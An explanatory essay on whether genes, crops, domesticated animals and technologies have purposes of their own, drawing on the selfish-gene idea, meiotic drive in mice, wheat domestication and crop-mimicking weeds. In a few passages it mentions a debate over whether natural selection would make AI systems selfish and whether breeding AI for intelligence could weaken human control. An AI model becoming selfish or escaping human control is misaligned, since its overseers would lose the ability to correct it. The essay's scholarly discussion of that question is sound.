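# Do technologies and ideas have purposes of their own, beyond what people prefer?

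## What purpose talk would have to add

Purpose talk describes things without minds as though they wanted something. People say that wheat domesticated humankind, that a rumour is looking for its next listener, or that an algorithm is after our attention. Biologists have talked about genes this way since the 1970s, mostly knowing that it is figurative, and the habit has spread to customs, technologies and computer programs. Philosophers disagree about when such talk explains something and when it only restates a fact about the people who bred the crop, passed on the rumour or built the algorithm.

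One could explain the number of fluffy poodles in the world by saying "the poodle's genes exploit our taste for cuteness" or "people like fluffy dogs". Both explanations rest on the same events, in which people kept the fluffier puppies and bred from them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks the first explanation teaches nothing to someone who already knows the second, and calls such talk "redundant and misleading". He had already argued the point with his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper on whether AI systems will evolve to be selfish. They claim that where people do the selecting, calling the selected thing selfish or purposeful adds nothing to an account of those people's preferences.

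Whether the claim holds depends heavily on what "purpose" and "preference" mean, and both words have several meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Replicators and metaphorical selfishness

The modern form of purpose talk comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he introduced the replicator, which he later defined as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The relevant replicators here are those whose own features affect how often they are copied, such as genes, texts and programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins held that replicators last a long time in the form of copies, produce many copies, and are copied accurately. Replicators can depend on other things to copy them. Genes rely on molecular machinery, much as a page relies on a photocopier.

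Dawkins uses "selfish" in a narrow sense. Different versions of a gene, known as alleles, compete for the same place on a chromosome, so one can become more common only if another becomes rarer. A gene is selfish if its effects increase its own share, whatever they do to anything else. This definition doesn't involve motives, and a selfish gene may well produce a generous animal, such as one that feeds relatives who carry the same gene. Poodle genes are selfish too, because they became common through their effects, such as a fluffy coat.

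Selection itself requires very little. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions in 1970:

1. Individuals in a population differ (variation).
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness).
3. Offspring resemble their parents in the relevant respects (heredity).

Poodles meet all three, and so do bacteria in a hospital. As Boudry and Friederich point out, the conditions are silent about who or what does the selecting. A breeder with a plan satisfies them as well as a drought does. It follows that nobody can settle the question about poodles by showing that they evolved by natural selection in Lewontin's sense. Everyone agrees that they did. (Biologists do dispute whether selection needs replicators at all. Dawkins held that it does, while other accounts ask only for reproduction with some resemblance, which may matter for customs and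 technologies that people seldom copy exactly.)

### Purposes that come from history

Some philosophers think a thing without a mind can literally have a purpose. The best-known account is Ruth Millikan's. Roughly, a thing has an effect as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that had this effect, and it exists partly because they had it (Millikan 1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*). A plainer name for this is "selected purpose". The philosopher Garson gives the example of zebra stripes. According to the leading theory, tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped ancestors suffered fewer bites and left more descendants. So the stripes are for deterring flies. This is a claim about the past, and it doesn't imply that the zebra or the stripes have any foresight.

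The account must distinguish traits that are selected *for* from traits that are merely carried along. Suppose a breeder selects puppies only for their fluffy coats, and every fluffy puppy in the litter also has a black nose. Black noses will spread, although the breeder didn't select for them. For a trait to be selected for, Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, requires that the trait itself caused an effect and that the effect caused the trait to be copied, in competition with variants that lacked it.

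A thing's history also explains how it can fail at its purpose. A deaf ear is still for hearing, because ears continued to exist by making hearing possible. Clouds produce rain and so play a part in the water cycle, but they cannot malfunction, because no lineage of clouds survived by producing rain better than others did.

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that an organism's genetic program explains why it has a trait, and that the trait's useful effects do not. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If the trait saved the lives of some of an animal's ancestors, it helped to produce that animal, including its genetic program. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but the question is still open, and Christie, Brusse and colleagues reexamine it in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*

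On Millikan's definition, the poodle's coat has a selected purpose, which is to please people, because earlier coats of the kind were passed on for pleasing people. But that purpose is just the human preference described as a fact about the dog. A tool gets its purpose even more directly, from the intentions of whoever made it. Selected purposes are therefore easy to find, and finding one does not refute the redundancy claim. The interesting case would be a thing whose selected purpose differs from anything people want from it. Millikan's definition leaves room for that, because it also covers words and customs.

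The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a different defence of purpose talk, which is that it helps us predict behaviour. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. In a passage reproduced in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett explains that one works out what the thing ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The usual example is a chess program. Hardly anyone can predict its next move from the circuits, but assuming that it wants to win and sees that the rook is undefended works quite well. Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this way has beliefs and desires, and researchers have since tried to develop this idea into formal measures of goal-directedness.

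Again, the stance is too easy to take. Someone can take it towards poodle genes and "predict" fluffy coats, but only because they already know what breeders like. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha accepts talk of agents and goals only where there is "unity of purpose", meaning that the supposed agent's parts work towards one goal. For an organism, that goal is normally its own fitness. He is more sceptical of talk that treats natural selection itself as the agent.

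### What "human preferences" can mean

"People like fluffy dogs" needs analysis because it can conflate three things, which cigarettes illustrate. Many smokers, asked on a calm afternoon, would say they would rather not smoke. That is their endorsed preference, what they would say they want on reflection. The same people buy another packet in the evening, and that is their revealed choice, what they in fact pick. The deciding factor in which variants survive and multiply, whether or not anyone wanted it to be, is the selection criterion. For cigarette designs, it is perhaps how strongly a brand brings its buyers back.

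For a poodle breeder with a clear idea of a good coat, all three coincide, which makes the example feel simple. They can differ even in ordinary husbandry. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders set out to change a stock, from unconscious selection, in which they favour certain animals and change the stock without intending to. In the unconscious case, owners' preferences about individual dogs determine what the breed will look like in a century, although nobody has a preference about that outcome.

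Now put each meaning into the redundancy claim. Suppose "preference" covers whatever got chosen. Then any trait that spread through human hands spread because people preferred it, and no discovery could ever count against the claim. Someone who copies out a threatening chain letter in a fright has "preferred" it to the other post. The claim comes out true, but it is nearly empty. (Only nearly, because one can sometimes measure choices separately, by offering people two options and watching, and then check whether those choices account for what spread.)

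If "preference" means what people endorse, the claim is substantive and could be false. It implies that when people do the selecting, the traits that spread are the ones they would approve of on reflection, which leaves nothing for a technology's or idea's own "interests" to explain. That seems false in the smoker's case.

Boudry grants that tobacco companies designed cigarettes for maximum appeal and addictiveness, but replies that the harm still comes from human intentions such as profit-making. He is right that a selector endorses the result, but that selector is the manufacturer, not the smoker. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher who find his view too reassuring, had also asked who was controlling whom when humans bred sugar beet for more sucrose or cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry replies that this merely extends familiar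 worries about addiction. That may be so, but across these examples "preference" has meant a breeder's considered taste, a firm's wish for profit and a user's craving. A defender of the redundancy claim has to say whose preference explains a trait, and in which sense, before looking at the trait, because afterwards it will always be possible to find someone who wanted it.

Boudry and Friederich allow that talk of selfish ideas can be useful where people copy rituals, beliefs or songs without much thought, so they do not hold the empty version. The remaining dispute is about how many cases are like this.

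### A test

The two sentences about poodles compete only if they lead somebody to expect different things. That suggests a procedure for any particular case:

1. Predict the trait from what the selectors wanted.
2. Predict it from what would help the thing get copied.
3. Find a trait on which the two predictions differ.
4. See which prediction was right.
5. Ask whether a plain causal account, without purpose words, does as well.

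Most popular examples of purpose talk don't produce a prediction that differs from one based on people's preferences. A poodle's coat, for example, is what we would expect whether it was shaped by what breeders like or by what multiplies poodle genes, so it isn't evidence for either explanation over the other. Once a trait is known, almost anyone can also invent a human want that it satisfies or a way in which it helps its own spread. Evidence for the wants therefore has to come from something other than the trait, such as what people said, paid for or tried to get rid of.

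Even if people's preferences don't explain why a technology or idea persists, it may not have a purpose of its own, because a plain causal account may explain it. *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (MacIntyre, 2015) observes that walkers keep a path in existence without meaning to. They intend only to get from one place to another, and a trodden route is the easiest way. Walking flattens the grass and flat grass attracts more walkers, which is enough to explain why the path persists. Saying that the path recruits walkers for its own upkeep adds nothing to that explanation. Defenders of purpose talk can reply that people reason far better about agents with goals than about frequencies and feedback, so talk of purposes helps them notice effects they would otherwise miss. That helps the investigator, but it gives no reason to think that the path has a goal.

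### Genes that spread while harming their carrier

Describing DNA as selfish was clearly useful in one class of cases in biology. Most animals carry two versions of each chromosome, and each sperm or egg normally has an equal chance of getting either one. Segregation distorters, also known as meiotic drivers, are stretches of DNA that bias those odds. One in the fruit fly, called *Segregation Distorter*, acts through a gene that destroys developing sperm if they carry a certain block of repeated DNA on the rival chromosome. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* explains that only rival chromosomes with more than about a hundred repeats are vulnerable. Most of the surviving sperm carry the distorter.

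Biologists have studied one distorter in the house mouse, the *t* haplotype, in great detail. It is a long section of chromosome 17 that is inherited as a block, because several inversions keep it from exchanging material with its partner chromosome in all but rare cases. A male with one copy passes it to over 90% of his offspring, instead of the usual 50%. But mice with two copies die before birth or, with some variants, are sterile if male. Males with one copy also do badly when their sperm compete with another male's. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, cite mating experiments in which such males sired only 11% of the young when the female had also mated with an ordinary male.

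Nobody breeds wild mice for their *t* haplotypes, so the test has to replace what selectors wanted with what would benefit the mouse by raising the number of its surviving offspring. The model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* has the same structure. Without interference, every individual shows the trait value that is best for itself. A "trait distorter" shifts the trait away from that value, which increases the distorter's own transmission.

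The two predictions differ sharply on the coin toss. A mouse gains nothing from disabling half its own sperm, but a gene can gain a lot. Suppose a male would otherwise father ten pups. An ordinary chromosome would reach five of them. If carrying *t* left him with only six pups, *t* would still reach about 5.4 of them, more than the ordinary chromosome's five, even though he had lost 40% of his family. The observed figure of 90% is what the copying prediction requires, and no account based on the mouse's own benefit comes near it.

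A second trait, the tendency to leave home, gives a subtler test. When a female also mates with a rival male, the same multiplication puts *t* at a disadvantage. In a shared litter of ten, the carrier fathers about one pup, and *t* reaches roughly that one. An ordinary male who fathered half the litter would pass any given chromosome to two or three. Females mate with several males more often where mice are crowded, so *t* does well in sparse populations and badly in dense ones. It also does badly where it is already common, because two carriers who mate lose some of their young. If copies of *t* are what matter, carriers should tend to leave home, especially from crowded places.

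An earlier field study of free-living mice had found this pattern. At average density, young carriers of both sexes were 48% more likely to emigrate than other mice, and the gap grew with crowding. Runge and Lindholm then tried to confirm it under controlled conditions. They put 136 young mice, half of them carriers, into outdoor enclosures in groups of eight or sixteen, and counted a mouse as having dispersed if it swam across a water barrier to a cage on the other side. Twenty-four mice dispersed, sixteen of them carriers. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 unadjusted, 0.03 after adjusting for sex). The predicted effect of crowding was not clear. A quarter of the carriers dispersed at either density, compared with 20% of the other mice in the smaller groups and 8% in the larger ones, a difference in the predicted direction that could be due to chance. Contrary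 to the hypothesis, carriers were also no more active on a running wheel.

Dispersal is weaker evidence of selfishness than the biased toss, because leaving can benefit the carrier as well as the gene. As Runge and Lindholm note, a carrier male is himself better off away from sperm competition, so we would expect him to leave under either prediction. Females provide a better test. A carrier female has no sperm to lose, but her move may place her sons where *t* thrives, which would do more to increase copies of *t* than to increase the number of her descendants. The field study found more emigration among carrier females, but in the enclosures too few females left for a separate analysis.

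The copying prediction also fails if one applies it too simply and expects a gene with a 90% success rate to be nearly everywhere. Models that included only the biased toss and the death of double carriers predicted far more *t* than anyone finds, and Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, watched it decline significantly in one wild population over five and a half years. The models left out the females' behaviour. In *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) found that 47% of 682 litters had more than one father. The fruit fly's distorter likewise stays below 10% in each population. More generally, *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes how a spreading driver creates selection for anything elsewhere in the genome that suppresses it, and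 how the two can go through repeated rounds of drive and suppression. A biologist who knows what would benefit one gene therefore knows what sort of effect to look for, but not how far the gene will spread.

Purpose talk still has to be compared with a plain causal account, and one exists for the mouse. In *Selfish migrants*, Runge, Kokko and Lindholm (2022) simulated 49 patches with room for about fifty mice each. In every round the mice stay or move, mate, give birth and die. Moving carries a 30% risk of death. Each chromosome has numbers that set how likely its bearer is to move, and these numbers mutate in tiny steps. Nothing in the program represents a goal. Even so, the *t* chromosomes consistently evolved to make their carriers more likely to move than ordinary mice, particularly out of crowded patches. By changing the harmful effects of *t* one at a time, Runge and colleagues traced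 this result to the weak sperm that *t* causes and to the death or sterility of mice with two copies. They also found that it occurs only when patches differ at least moderately in density.

The simulation came after the field result, so it explains the finding but did not predict it. It is still more informative than the selfish description. "The gene wants to get out of the crowd" doesn't imply that the effect should weaken in a uniform landscape, and it obscures the possibility, which Runge and colleagues raise, that a mouse that leaves home will land somewhere just as crowded.

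Even here, we can drop the purpose words, but we still have to count copies of *t* separately from how well the mice do. The two measures give different answers, and only the count of copies predicts the biased inheritance. "Selfish" is a short, vivid name for that method of counting. For the name to fit the poodle's genes in the same way, someone would have to find a trait that multiplied them even though the people choosing the puppies did not want it.

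## Dogs and crops bred to human taste

Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect such a trait in animals whose breeding people control. Their example is the cocker spaniel, and their argument has four steps:

1. Breeding meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.
2. The selfish-gene metaphor therefore covers spaniels as well as wild mice. One can say that spaniel genes manipulate breeders into copying them, by building irresistibly cute animals.
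3. This adds no prediction. We expect floppy ears and fluffy fur because we know that breeders find them cute.
4. Talk of selfish replicators therefore gains traction "mainly when there is no other intentional agent doing the selecting".

The first step is uncontroversial. *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon, who considers artificial selection a type of natural selection. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which the example of dogs supports well. Many breeders wanted meek, obedient animals, and killed or refused to breed from dogs that attacked people. Others bred dogs to fight. Because the genes in both lines were "selfish" in the same sense, the breeders' preferences, rather than the genes' selfishness, explain why one line became gentle and the other vicious.

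Boudry and Friederich also think the metaphor invites a mistake. Wild animals tend to look after themselves, and it is tempting to infer that anything with selfish genes will do the same. But a spaniel that has never bitten anyone carries genes as selfish as a wolf's. (They were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish.)

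Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that genes have "interests" because a gene's effects influence how common it becomes. By that standard, a spaniel's genes have interests too, since cuter puppies leave more descendants. His objection must therefore be that we can't learn anything about spaniels from these interests that we couldn't learn by asking the breeders.

### Degrees of control

Few breeders have complete control, and most house cats choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat domestication as a matter of degree, using a framework that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith introduced in 2009. He imagines a "Darwinian space" in which every evolving population has a position. Each dimension measures one feature of the population, such as:

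- how accurately its members copy their traits to the next generation
- whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in success (a "smooth fitness landscape")
- how far success depends on an individual's own features and not on luck

Wild animals are close to the standard case of Darwinian evolution. Slime moulds are further from it because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body. Empires are marginal cases because they grow and shrink without having offspring in any well-defined sense. Most computer viruses are also marginal, since they multiply but don't vary.

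Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far an intelligent agent directs the process. An agent can use foresight both in producing variants and in choosing among them. Aircraft designers do both, because they understand enough physics to propose a promising wing and then test it. Traditional breeders had to wait for mutations, so they could use foresight only in choosing. Boudry and Friederich think choosing influences the result more, so a dog breed can count as highly directed even though its mutations are random.

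This is a sensible way to handle cats, but it doesn't independently support the redundancy claim. A dog breed is close to a wolf pack on most of the other dimensions, such as accurate copying of DNA and inheritance from two parents. They differ much only in direction, and the idea that talk of purposes becomes less useful as direction increases comes from the spaniel argument, not from Godfrey-Smith's space. A whole population may also be the wrong thing to place in that space, since a kennel owner might choose coats with great care and never notice that friendlier dogs were getting more chances to mate.

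### Sweeter beet and stronger cannabis

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone imposing it. They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet and cannabis. Those are breeder scenarios, where Boudry and Friederich's case should be strongest.

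The question comes from a discussion of how simple organisms can manipulate clever ones. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the discussion starts with the rabies virus, which changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread, and moves on to human weaknesses such as the appetite for sugar and sensitivity to THC.

But the rabies virus got its abilities without a breeder. Nobody selected the strains that made dogs bite, and we would never expect such strains from what dogs or people want. Nineteenth-century breeders of sugar beet, by contrast, tested individual roots for sugar and saved seed from the sweetest. Over time they raised the crop's sugar content from well under a tenth of its weight to about a sixth. Boudry says of beet, as he does of poodles, that "manipulation" is a grand name for giving people what they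 crave, and for beet this seems right.

Cannabis is a better test because people have bred it in two directions. Growers who sell it as a drug have raised its THC content. Growers who want fibre or seed have to keep THC very low to stay within the law (the limit for hemp is 0.3% in the United States), and they have varieties that contain almost none. We can predict both results from the growers' aims, but only the first from the idea that cannabis exploits our liking for intoxication. Extending that idea to include our liking for hemp products such as rope would require first finding out what hemp growers wanted.

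Part of the disagreement comes from the word "control". If it means deciding which plants reproduce, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry agree that people were in charge. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their view that breeders chose traits with no bearing on people's ability to manage reproduction, so people kept that control through thousands of years of breeding. They worry that AI developers will select for intelligence, which might weaken control. If "control" means affecting what people do, sugar has some over a person who reaches for another biscuit, but this is a fact about the person's appetite and doesn't help us predict anything new about sugar beet.

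In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues object, with AI in mind, that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong when breeders judge only outward results, because testing may miss rare and disastrous faults. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about the underlying genetics. He and Friederich had already conceded that the method was risky, giving the example of potatoes, which breeders have repeatedly made poisonous by accident when a dormant gene became active again.

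Nobody wanted poisonous potatoes, so they can't be predicted from breeders' preferences. But they give little support to the view that crops have purposes of their own, because the poison did not spread the variety through people's fields. It came along with traits that breeders did choose, as black noses came along with fluffy coats in the earlier example. An account of a crop in terms of human preferences has to allow for such accidents, which are not evidence of a purpose.

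### Wheat as the domesticator

The best-known account of crops as if they had purposes comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *History's Biggest Fraud*, a chapter of his book *Sapiens*, he blames the hardships of early farming on "a handful of plant species, including wheat, rice and potatoes", and claims that these plants domesticated humans rather than the reverse. The journalist Michael Pollan makes a gentler claim about apples, tulips, marijuana and potatoes in *The Botany of Desire*, where he describes the relationship as reciprocal, like the one between flowers and bees. In his introduction, quoted in the review *The Botany of Desire by Michael Pollan* (2015), he says it makes just as much sense to see domestication as something the plants have done to us, "a clever evolutionary strategy for advancing their own interests".

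In a passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Pollan argues that it makes no difference to a flower whether bees or Ottoman Turks find it attractive, because either way the plants with the attractive trait leave more offspring. Boudry and Friederich would presumably say that Turks are intentional agents and that bees, at best, barely are. But a bee's attraction to certain colours predicts the colour of flowers much as a breeder's taste predicts the ears of spaniels, even though the bee plans nothing.

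Unlike ordinary flowers, some orchids give bees no reward. They look and smell like female bees, and males carry their pollen while trying to mate with them. We couldn't predict the orchids' appearance and smell from what is good for the bee. So talk of a plant's purposes may be redundant whenever the selector, whether a bee or a person, gets what it was after, whether or not it selects intentionally. Pollan's tulips would then be like ordinary flowers, and his plant's-eye view would be another way of describing Ottoman taste.

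Harari's claim is stronger because he thinks the arrangement left people worse off. Taken literally, the claim that wheat domesticated people fails the usual test of domestication, which is control over reproduction. Farmers chose which wheat to sow, and wheat had no such control over how farmers reproduced. The claim could still be a useful exaggeration if thinking about the interests of wheat explained changes in the wheat or in the people that thinking about farmers did not.

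### Ears that hold their grain

When an ear of wild wheat ripens, it breaks apart and drops its seeds, which is how the plant sows itself. Botanists call this shattering. In domesticated wheat, the ear stays whole until someone threshes it. This is convenient for farmers, but a wild plant with the same trait could barely reproduce.

Wheat could evolve tough ears without anyone planning it. Suppose people cut ripe wild wheat with sickles. Many of the brittle ears have already lost grain, and more falls off as the stalks shake, while a rare mutant with tough ears keeps all its grain. If people then sow part of what they gathered, the mutant makes up a slightly larger share of the new field than of the old one. Its share grows again at every harvest, even if nobody notices that the ears differ.

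In *Measured Domestication Rates in Wild Wheats and Barley* (1990), Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies combined trial harvests of wild cereals with a mathematical model to estimate how fast domestication could happen. They concluded that a crop could become fully domesticated within two centuries, and perhaps in 20 to 30 years, without any conscious selection. This required favourable farming practices, such as harvesting the crop when it was nearly ripe and sowing the seed on new ground each year, away from grain dropped by brittle-eared plants.

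Wheat domestication was actually much slower. For *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?* (2006), Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined charred remains from sites in Syria and Turkey. The base of each spikelet, the small unit that holds the grain, has a smooth scar if it dropped off a brittle ear by itself and a torn one if somebody had to break it off a tough ear. They found that tough ears gradually replaced brittle ones over more than a thousand years. In *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (2014), Dorian Fuller and colleagues compared crops from several parts of the world and found that such changes generally took from several centuries to several millennia. For the wheats and barley of the Near East, archaeobotanists now usually estimate about two thousand years.

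A rough calculation shows how weak the selection must have been. Wheat lives for one year and mostly fertilises itself, so we can treat the tough-eared and brittle types as separate lines that breed true. If tough-eared plants leave (1 + *s*) descendants for every one that brittle plants leave, the ratio of tough to brittle grows by that factor at each harvest. For tough-eared plants to go from 1% of the field to 99%, the ratio has to grow from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of about 9,800. Over 2,000 harvests, that needs an *s* of only about 0.005, or one extra descendant for every 200. Over 200 harvests, it would need an advantage of nearly 5%. A farmer who wanted tough ears and sowed only those could have finished in a few seasons.

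So the farmers almost certainly weren't breeding for tough ears, at least for most of that time. Darwin would have called this unconscious selection. In *On the Origin of Species*, he gives the example of two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners started from the same stock and bred it pure for more than fifty years. Neither owner wanted to alter the stock, but the flocks ended up looking like different varieties. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) argues that Darwin meant the comparison between breeders and nature as more than a teaching aid, and that he was generalising from evidence breeders and growers had built up over centuries. For him, unconscious selection lay between deliberate breeding and natural selection, because people did the selecting but didn't intend the result.

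Boudry would probably say that this doesn't strain the redundancy claim. When Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that AI models which anyone can copy and modify are more like an ecology than like husbandry, he answered that medieval crops and dogs also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, whose decisions were often unconscious. He counts all of that as domestication. Tough ears also suited the farmers, who would surely have welcomed them if asked.

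The farmers' preferences don't settle how the wheat would evolve. They wanted grain to eat, and there was more than one way to get it. Some foragers gather wild grass seed by beating the ripe heads over a basket. This collects the seeds that come loose easily and leaves the tough ears standing, so sowing from the basket would favour brittle plants. Cutting the crop while it was still green would favour neither type, because none of the grain would have fallen yet. People want the same thing in each case, but the wheat evolves differently depending on the tool they use and when they harvest.

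To predict tough ears, we have to ask which seeds get sown. That question comes from the copying side of the test, and it is more useful here than a question about taste. The advantage is small, because the answer conflicts with nothing the farmers wanted. It is also entirely about sickles, baskets and ripeness, so calling the tough ear a strategy of the wheat adds nothing. But the redundancy claim needs a slight correction. Where selection is unconscious, people's preferences explain only part of a crop, and what they happened to do while pursuing those preferences explains the rest.

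### What farming did to farmers

Harari argues that the average farmer worked harder than the average forager and ate worse, while the extra food went into "population explosions and pampered elites". Skeletal evidence gives this some support. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues studied the bones and ancient DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. They used the DNA to adjust for inherited differences in height, since farmers and foragers often had different ancestors. After this adjustment, the first farmers were nearly four centimetres shorter than earlier people. Heights recovered over the following ages.

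Short stature usually points to poor food or frequent illness in childhood. Marks of long illness on bones are harder to interpret. They are more common at many early farming sites, but they take time to form, so a person who died quickly of an infection leaves a healthy-looking skeleton. Early farmers' health also varied from place to place, so "farming made people less healthy" is fair only as a summary of mixed evidence.

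Meanwhile their numbers grew, even though they were sicker. A study of living foragers, *Reproductive trade-offs in extant hunter-gatherers* (2016), suggests how this could have happened. Abigail Page and colleagues studied the Agta of the Philippines, whose camps range from mobile to settled. In the more settled camps, people had more infections and more of their children died, but the women had enough additional babies to end up with more surviving children. The Agta live beside a modern economy, so they are an imperfect stand-in for people of ten thousand years ago, but they show that worse health and faster population growth can go together.

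The benefit to wheat doesn't explain why farmers were short and in bad health, since wheat would have spread at least as well among tall ones. Their bad health probably came from crowding, living beside their own waste and animals, and relying on a few starchy foods. Rice or maize would probably have had much the same effect. A selfish-gene explanation would also need evidence that some strains of wheat harmed their growers more than others did and spread *because* of that harm, as the *t* haplotype spreads by disabling rival sperm. The archaeological findings about tough ears don't show this.

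Farming did not benefit wheat at people's expense, whether we count copies of DNA or judge by wellbeing. It only seems to have done so if we measure wheat by its numbers and people by their wellbeing. A *Book Review* (2016) of *Sapiens* quotes Harari's point that a few million farm animals have become billions, including more than 25 billion chickens, and that this is a triumph from the "narrow evolutionary perspective" that counts copies of DNA. By that count, farming was also a triumph for humans, who went from a few million to over eight billion. The early farmers may well have been worse off in wellbeing, but wheat has no wellbeing to compare with theirs.

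Harari is right that nobody chose the outcome, which a simple appeal to preferences would miss. A family that planted a little more wheat wanted more food next year, and the extra food fed extra children, who then could not live by foraging on the same land. If "preference" means what people would endorse on reflection, many early farmers might have rejected the life their grandchildren led. Human choices still caused that life, one season at a time, and we can explain the trap without attributing anything to wheat except that it was edible and easy to store.

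### Which species count as domesticated

The redundancy claim covers domesticated things, so it depends heavily on what "domesticated" means, which biologists still dispute. Boudry and Friederich define it by control of reproduction, which they call the most common criterion for animals. This definition favors the claim, because a trait that people bred against would rarely last in a population whose breeding they fully controlled.

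Several researchers want to drop human control from the definition of domestication. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Invited reply*, defend a 2025 proposal by Robert Spengler and others to identify domestication by evolved changes in a population's traits, without assuming how they came about. (Spengler has also written a book subtitled *How Plants Evolved to Exploit Humanity*, so ideas like Harari's also exist among specialists.) Other critics, Kosovsky and colleagues, objected that the proposal nearly erases the difference between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people. Spengler and Oliveira accept this as "largely correct" and don't seem troubled by it.

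Spengler and Oliveira mainly criticize a rival definition by Kathryn Lord and colleagues, who treat domestication as an evolutionary process resulting from interaction between humans and another species. Lord and colleagues classify a population by whether it can sustain itself away from human surroundings. By this standard, bed bugs are domestic and horses are not, since feral herds survive on their own. Spengler and Oliveira find the scheme too complicated and some of its classifications odd, though they are describing a view they oppose.

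The choice of definition determines whether wheat was domesticated from the first sowing, when people began to control which seeds were planted, or only centuries later, once its ears had become tough. The choice matters more for bed bugs. If they count as domesticated, the redundancy claim cannot hold for every domesticated species, because people have been trying to get rid of bed bugs for thousands of years.

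## Weeds that resemble crops and hens that lay fewer eggs

Weeds, like bed bugs, live among people who want to be rid of them. Weeding is a form of selection, since it affects which plants set seed. But while a dog breeder breeds from the animals he likes, a farmer pulls up the weeds he finds, and the next generation grows from the ones he missed.

In the early twentieth century, the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov described weeds that had come to resemble the crops around them, which biologists now call Vavilovian mimicry. Suppose, for example, that weeders in a rice field pull up 90% of the seedlings of a sprawling weed, but only 80% of a rare upright kind that looks a little like rice. The upright seedlings are then twice as likely to survive, at 20% rather than 10%. If all survivors set the same amount of seed, the upright kind doubles relative to the sprawling kind every year. If it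 starts as one weed in a thousand, it makes up about half the weeds after ten years.

More careful weeding can speed this up. If people pull up 99% of the sprawling seedlings and 90% of the upright ones, the field has far fewer weeds, but the upright kind now gains tenfold each year and reaches half in only three. The effect disappears if weeders miss both kinds equally often, or miss nothing at all. (Real fields change more slowly, partly because weed seeds can lie in the soil for years.)

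So when people remove some things and miss others, the traits that help things evade removal become more common, as long as those traits are inherited. This happens whatever people's reason for removing them. *Heavy human harvesting of a valuable medicinal plant leads to evolution* (2020), a post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, describes a wild plant that people dig up for medicine. Where they collect it most heavily, its leaves have evolved from green to greys and browns that are hard to see among the rocks. Ivory hunting has led to smaller tusks or none in some elephant populations.

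Ivory hunters like tusks just as poodle owners like fluffy coats, but the hunters' taste made tusks rarer. So to predict from people's tastes whether a trait will become more common, we also need to know whether they breed or kill the animals that have it.

### Rye, a weed that became a crop

Besides weeding by sight, farmers clean their seed before sowing it, by sieving it or by throwing it in the air so that the wind carries off anything light. A weed's seeds get through if they are about as big and heavy as the crop's, whatever the plant looks like.

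Vavilov thought that rye began this way, as a weed of wheat and barley. Rye that held on to its grain until harvest was gathered with the crop. Farmers then threw out the small rye grains but kept the large ones in with their seed. When they took their wheat into colder and poorer land, rye grew better than wheat. Each harvest contained more rye, until people began to sow it on purpose. Some archaeologists think that people in Syria deliberately grew rye much earlier, but the usual account is still that rye became a crop in Europe after spreading as a weed.

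If Vavilov was right, rye's large grains and tough ears first spread while farmers were trying to get rid of it. Farmers would choose these traits in a cereal, so anyone who looked only at modern rye would conclude that people had bred it to have them.

### Barnyard grass in rice paddies

The best genetic evidence for this kind of mimicry comes from barnyard grass, one of the worst weeds of rice. It usually sprawls and has red stems, but a form found in Asian paddies grows upright on green stems, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice.

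In *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019) compared the two forms in the Yangtze basin. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes the fieldwork. In 2017 the team grew over 800 samples of the weed from around China in an experimental paddy, treating them like rice and growing each sample three times over. They repeated the trial in 2018 with about 250 of the samples. A plant's shape depends partly on where it grows, so growing all the samples together shows which differences are inherited.

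The main difference was in the angle of the tillers, the side shoots of a grass. Mimics hold them nearly upright, as rice does. Ye and colleagues estimated from the genomes that the mimics split off from ordinary barnyard grass about 1,000 years ago and descend from a fairly small number of plants. The parts of the genome that show signs of selection contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's architecture, including *LAZY1*, which is known to control tiller angle. Some of the 87 may not have contributed to the mimicry, since a gene can spread just because it is next to a useful one.

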